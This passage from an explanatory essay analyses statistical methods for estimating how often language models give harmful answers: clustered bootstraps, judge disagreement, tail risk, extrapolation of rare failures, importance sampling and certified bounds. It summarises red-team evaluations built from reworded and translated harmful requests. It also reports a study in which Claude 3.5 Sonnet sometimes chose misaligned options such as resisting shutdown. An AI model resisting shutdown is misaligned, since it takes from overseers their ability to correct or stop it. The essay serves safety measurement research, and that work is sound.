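The other choices matter much more. Pooling the conversations would lower the average from 40.1% to 32.2%, because CoSafe, the largest suite, has the lowest harm rate. Treating the five suites as a sample of safety tests in general would increase the confidence interval's half-width from 1.8 to 21 points.

Clustering has a large effect when an evaluator makes many prompts from each original request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench requests into more than 200,000 prompts by translating them into 60 languages, rewording them and changing details such as names and substances. Their bootstrap treats each original request and all the prompts made from it as one cluster. For the model Apertus 8B, 10.1% of answers to the translated harmful prompts were harmful, with an interval of 8.4% to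 11.9%. About 1,100 independent prompts would give an equally wide interval, so the prompts give much less precision than their number suggests.

Every draw uses the same 60 languages, so the interval covers new requests in those languages but not new languages. Neuwinger and colleagues weight 44 languages equally on a second set of prompts, from WildGuard. They mark several cells where a language has fewer than 30 scored answers, and such a language has the same outsized influence as Mistral 7B. Their bootstrap also gives an interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for two models that refused all the original English requests from HarmBench. With 200 independent requests, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.5%.

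*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models on simulated social-engineering conversations, resamples 20 families of scenarios. Twenty is few for a cluster bootstrap, and the scenarios are constructed, so the paper warns against reading its intervals as guarantees for a deployed population. Some rates, such as harm after a tool call, are undefined when a resample contains no eligible cases, and the bootstrap leaves those draws out.

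### One judge for every suite

Averaging over suites reduces errors that differ between suites, but not an error they all share. Suppose an evaluator runs ten suites like the earlier worked example, each with 10,000 outputs and a flag rate of 3%, and corrects them all with the same sensitivity and specificity, estimated from one calibration set of 100 harmful and 400 harmless outputs. Adding suites shrinks only the variance that comes from the flag rate, which was less than 6% of the total for a single suite. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the average therefore falls only from 1.69 to 1.64 percentage points. Treating the ten corrected rates as independent would wrongly give 1.69/√10 = 0.53 points.

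Ten separate calibration sets of the same size would achieve the half-width of 0.53 points, but they would need 5,000 human labels. With a budget of 500, the evaluator can label 10 harmful and 40 harmless outputs from each suite and correct each suite with its own labels. The half-width of the average stays at about 1.64 points, but the average no longer depends on the judge having the same error rates on every suite. The estimates for individual suites, however, become nearly useless, with half-widths of about five points.

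Real judges do behave differently from suite to suite. Ma and colleagues scored the same outputs with six judges. These are the average harm rates over the five suites for Qwen3 8B, before training and after training with the version of their method that needs no judge:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (main results) | 53.9% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.2% | 7.1% |
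| StrongREJECT | 51.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 50.7% | 8.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 51.5% | 4.9% |

The published interval for the 6.6% average is ±0.9 points, and only one of the other five judges' averages falls inside it. All six judges show a large reduction in harm after training, so that finding is much more reliable than the 6.6% figure itself. The gap between judges also varies by suite. On CoSafe, StrongREJECT labels 26% of the trained model's answers as harmful and Llama Guard 3 labels none, while on AdvBench the two differ by only one point, so a correction measured on AdvBench would be wrong for CoSafe.

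Neuwinger and colleagues found the same pattern when they rescored 5,000 answers with other judges. Their main judge was stricter about what counts as harm, but the large effects mostly kept their direction.

The seven-model average also relies on one judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 400 outputs. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, the harm rate in that sample would be off by 14 points, and adding more models would not reduce that error. The definition of harm matters as much. When Nawal and colleagues counted only grades of 4 and 5, which require explicitly prohibited content, the average fell from 74.5% to 59.5%. Most of the drop came from the two Llama models, whose rates fell by 33 and 36 points, while Mistral 7B stayed at 100%.

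### What an average conceals

An average can hide the result that matters most, even if it is precise and the judge is perfect. After training, the Qwen3 model in the table has an average harm rate of 6.6%, but its rate is 0.7% on CoSafe and 24.8% on the attacks written by people. A developer who expects skilled human attackers should plan for the 24.8% rate.

Harm can be just as uneven across the prompts of a single test. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three AI judges scored each answer between 0 and 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The four scores h₁ to h₄ combine into a log-risk:

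L = −ln( (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄) )

The log-risk is zero for a harmless answer and has practically no upper limit. The reported figures for each model are the mean log-risk and the CVaR95 (conditional value at risk), which is the mean log-risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 prompts here).

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR95 | Share of the mean from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
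| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

The last column is 5% of the CVaR95 divided by the mean. Harm is most concentrated in the model with the lowest average, where about 45 prompts account for more than half of its harm. For such a model, the mean depends mostly on how many of these prompts the test happens to include.

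CVaR95 and the mean rank the 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail. Their tails differ by only 8%. The published results for the 11 models do not support the abstract's claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, because the models whose tails differ twofold also have very different means.

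The tail is also harder to measure than the mean because it depends on few prompts. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times and could separate 80% of model pairs by CVaR95. Most of the unresolved pairs have similar scores, so the 8% difference may be noise. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. The scores are not probabilities of real harm. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the worst 45 are probably there because of one unlucky answer. An evaluator would have to repeat those prompts to learn which are reliably dangerous.

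## Harms too rare to count

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million times will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts, but will almost certainly cause harm in a deployment of billions. That rate is far below Kaur's boundary of about one in 72,000, beyond which even 100,000 prompts without a failure provide little information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper, therefore replaces the count of failures with each query's probability of producing one, and uses these probabilities to forecast harm in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

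### From single queries to a deployment

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. It can be well above zero for a query that the model refused every time an evaluator tried it. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. In a deployment of n queries, about one will have an elicitation probability above Q(n). Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

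- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Their forecast for it is Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

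The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 10,000 queries at 0.01% each, it is 63%.

An evaluation of m queries gives direct estimates of Q(n) only up to about n = m. To go further, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score that can take any value:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, and 10% has a score of −0.83. They then use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three families, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially in the tail:

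ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. Writing β for −1/a, the forecast is

score of Q(n) = score of Q(m) + β ln(n/m)

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore adds 2.3β to the score. The paper's extrapolation formula has the wrong sign on b. The argument for Gumbel over the other two families is an analogy with scaling laws in model training, so it needs experimental evidence.

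### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous substances, up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each question, and four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In most of these experiments, the harm being measured was the model producing one fixed sentence. A model's token probabilities give the exact chance of that sentence without sampling, but this method misses every other way of saying the same thing. Jones and colleagues split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared forecasts from the evaluation sets with outcomes in the deployment sets.

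The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores. A second set of experiments measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

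| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel tail has the lowest error in every row of the table, but an error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 47. The errors also vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the table, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude.

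Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel tail fit's error for behaviour frequency from 0.84 to 0.76, while the baseline's error rose from 3.31 to 4.04. The baseline fits a normal curve to ordinary queries, so a larger sample improves its description of those queries without correcting its tail.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested behavior closer to real harm. It sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a keyword. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 12 or 17 percentage points on average (the paper gives both figures), compared with 29 points for reusing the highest probability from the evaluation. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

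### The interval the forecast lacks

These forecasts have no confidence intervals. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, but one component of the uncertainty is easy to calculate. If the Gumbel assumption is exactly right, the nine gaps between the ten highest scores are, after rescaling, independent draws with mean β. Even the most efficient estimate of β from these gaps has a standard error of β/3, and least squares is less efficient.

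Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 queries gives estimates of 0.1% for Q(1,000) and 0.10 for β. The exact 95% interval for β, calculated from the nine gaps, is 0.057 to 0.219. The next table shows what each endpoint implies for larger deployments.

| Deployment queries | Forecast Q(n) if β = 0.057 | If β = 0.10 | If β = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.23% | 0.41% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.49% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
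| 1 million | 0.95% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 1 billion | 4.3% | 18% | 72% |

An error in β shifts the score by that error times ln(n/m), so the shift grows with each tenfold increase in n. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about seven at 10,000 queries and 23 at a million. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. In this example, that extrapolation would leave a developer unable to tell a worst query that works one time in 23 from one that works most of the time. The ranges are also too narrow, because the calculation treats Q(1,000) as known. Fitting the top 100 scores instead of the top ten would cut the error in β to about a tenth of its value, but many of those scores might not lie in the tail.

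In 63% of deployments, at least one of the n queries exceeds Q(n), so Q(n) is not an upper bound on the worst query either. To be 95% sure of covering the worst query, a developer would have to forecast Q(19.5n). At β = 0.10 and 100,000 queries, that raises the forecast from 1.3% to 3.9%, even if β is known exactly.

In practice, the fitted forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, so the method must overestimate the tail. The tail shares assigned to the ranked scores probably explain part of this. The highest score is on average β above the second-highest, but if the fit assigns them tail shares of 1/m and 2/m, a line with scale β puts them only 0.69β apart. Even if ten scores fell exactly at their average positions, the fitted β would be about 21% too large. Plug-in bias also raises the forecasts, because the conversion from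 scores back to probabilities curves upward for probabilities below 37%. For a safety claim, overestimating is better than underestimating, but nobody has shown that the margin is large enough to make the forecast a 95% bound.

Sampling noise adds to the overestimate when the elicitation probabilities are estimates. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 5% and an evaluator drew 100 answers to each, the ten highest estimates would typically be 11% or more. The fitted line would then predict an even higher maximum for a larger deployment, although every query is equally dangerous.

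The opposite error, underestimating the harm, is worse. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a family that always produces the harm. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and in that case its ten highest scores would give no sign that the family exists. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten. An interval for β can't account for this, because the line itself would be wrong. The interval also doesn't account for users who change their behaviour after release, since the method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source.

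### Importance sampling

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repetition takes many samples. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient method, and it applies to rare harms in general. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method: the evaluator samples from another distribution, called the proposal, under which harm is much more common, then weights the results to correct for the change.

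Let P(y) be the probability that the model under test gives answer y, and R(y) the probability under the proposal. With N answers drawn from R, and zᵢ equal to 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

ĥ = (1/N) × Σ zᵢ P(yᵢ)/R(yᵢ)

An answer that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as R(y) is above zero for every harmful answer that the model can give. Its variance is

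variance of ĥ = (1/N) × [ Σ P(y)²/R(y) − h² ]

where the sum runs over harmful answers only and h is the true harm rate. The variance would be zero if the proposal gave only harmful answers, in proportion to P. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing h, but a rough version helps a great deal.

Suppose h is one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If half of the proposal's answers are harmful and every harmful answer has the same weight, 500 answers drawn from the proposal give a standard error of 4.5% of h. Real weights vary because each is a product of one ratio per token. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error rises to 47% of h. A 200-token answer reaches that spread if the logarithms of its token ratios vary independently, each with a standard deviation of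 0.14.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use less safe versions of the target model as proposals. They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The saving would be far larger if the weights were equal, so in practice they are presumably very uneven. The estimates may also still be imprecise. If the twentyfold saving holds at one in 10,000, then 500 samples are as good as 10,000 ordinary ones, which would contain one harmful answer on average.

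The method fails, usually without warning, when the proposal almost never produces some kind of harm. Suppose the true rate of one in 10,000 consists of a familiar harm at 0.001% and an unfamiliar one at 0.009%. The proposal produces the familiar harm half the time and the unfamiliar one once in a million answers. A sample of 500 then has a 99.95% chance of missing the unfamiliar harm, and the estimate will be close to 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate, with a narrow interval around it. In the remaining 0.05% of cases, a single answer with a weight of 90 pushes the estimate to about 18%. These rare overestimates keep the estimate correct on average over many runs, but a single run will almost always underestimate the rate.

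The proposal can also be a mixture that draws a tenth of its answers from the original model. This would cap every weight at ten, which prevents the wild overestimates. It would probably still miss the unfamiliar harm, since 50 ordinary answers are unlikely to contain something that happens nine times in 100,000.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri avoid importance weights but again rely on a fitted line. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant, measure the harm rate at blends where harm is common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer answers, this method matched ordinary sampling at separating prompts that produced harm at least once in 100,000 answers from prompts that never did. Importance sampling did worse on the same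 test. But ranking prompts correctly doesn't require accurate rates, and the post doesn't report coverage for any interval. The fit also stops at the first blend with no harmful answers. At a true rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 answers enters the fit only if at least one is harmful, which gives a measured rate of 1% or more, so the last points in the fit tend to be too high.

Pernice and Aranguri also point out that they extrapolate the behaviour of one model on one prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues' Gumbel line may mostly describe how the prompts in a collection differ from one another.

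### Lower bounds that need no tail

A search for harmful answers can give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm instead of an estimate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all possible answers to one prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose three tokens with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 5% lead to text that already counts as harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. A second harmful branch with a probability of 0.3 in 100,000 raises the bound to 1.3 in 100,000, because no answer can follow both branches and so their probabilities add.

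The tree has too many branches to search completely. The algorithm ranks unfinished branches by their probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful answers, then extends the most promising one. If the result is harmful, the algorithm adds the branch's probability to the bound and stops extending that branch. Otherwise, it adds the most likely next tokens as new branches. Half of the computing budget goes to this search and half to completing promising branches.

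If the ranking is poor, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower, but still valid. Provided that each branch counts once, the total never exceeds the true probability, whereas a 95% lower limit can do so in 5% of repetitions. (The printed pseudocode doesn't remove a completed harmful branch from the list, so an implementation must do so.) More computation can only raise the bound.

The guarantee holds only if the evaluator has the model's token probabilities, at the temperature and candidate-token limit that users will face. Text that counts as harmful must also stay harmful whatever follows, so the judge cannot withdraw a flag because of a later correction. The bound applies to the judge's flags, so it counts false flags in full. Most of the experiments flagged any answer that contained a word from a short list, a method that can catch harmless answers too.

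The bounds can also be extremely low. These results, all at temperature 1.0, used a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method:

| Model and experiment | Share flagged in ordinary sampling | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Sound lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (I) | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B (II) | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B (VI) | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
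| Llama 3.1 8B (VII) | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, sampling found no harm, but the search proves that harm is possible. In the last two, ordinary sampling gives a much more informative lower limit. The sound bound in experiment VI is about 20 million times lower than the sampled rate, because a common harm can take a huge number of forms and the search adds up only a few of them.

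A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, and the search doesn't provide a useful one. In principle, one minus the total probability of the completed harmless branches is a sound upper bound, but when answers are long, those branches cover almost none of the probability. Nazeri and colleagues therefore use Clopper-Pearson upper bounds, which have the usual 2.5% chance of being too low. The 26.4% bound for Phi-4 corresponds to only 12 unflagged answers. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million unflagged answers to the same prompt. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lower and upper bounds put the probability between 0.00004% and 5.2%.

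### Certified bounds for conversations

Harm that emerges over several turns is also hard to measure because nobody can list all the conversations a model might have. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define a probability distribution over conversations and sample from it. For each of 68 HarmBench scenarios in their main tests, they collected about 100 related queries and linked those with similar meanings. A program draws sequences of queries under one of four rules. One picks queries independently, two follow the links, and the last also depends on whether the model refused. GPT-4o judges the answers, and a conversation counts as a failure if any answer reveals the harmful information.

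With 50 conversations per scenario and rule, the Clopper-Pearson interval applies directly because the program draws each conversation independently. Few of the fixed prompt lists used in safety testing consist of independent draws. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of a tail.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median interval under the first rule ran from 72.1% to 93.5%. For Amazon's Nova Premier, it ran from 0% to 7.1%, the best result any model could get, because the upper limit is still 7.1% after no failures in 50 trials.

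Each published interval runs from the median lower limit to the median upper limit across scenarios, so it doesn't have 95% coverage for any stated harm rate. A model that never failed in 51% of the scenarios and always failed in the rest would have a median interval of 0% to 7.1%. Only the underlying intervals, one for each scenario and rule, have guaranteed coverage.

Each guarantee also depends on the rule for drawing conversations. For Mistral Large on chemical and biological scenarios, the median interval was 55.4% to 82.1% when the program picked queries independently and 31.8% to 60.7% when it followed the links without steering toward a harmful final query. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different populations of conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that 100 queries allow up to ten billion sequences of five, far more than any fixed benchmark contains. But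 the average harm rate over those sequences can be low even if one of them always works. A uniform draw would select that sequence with a probability of one in ten billion, while an attacker who knew it would use it every time.
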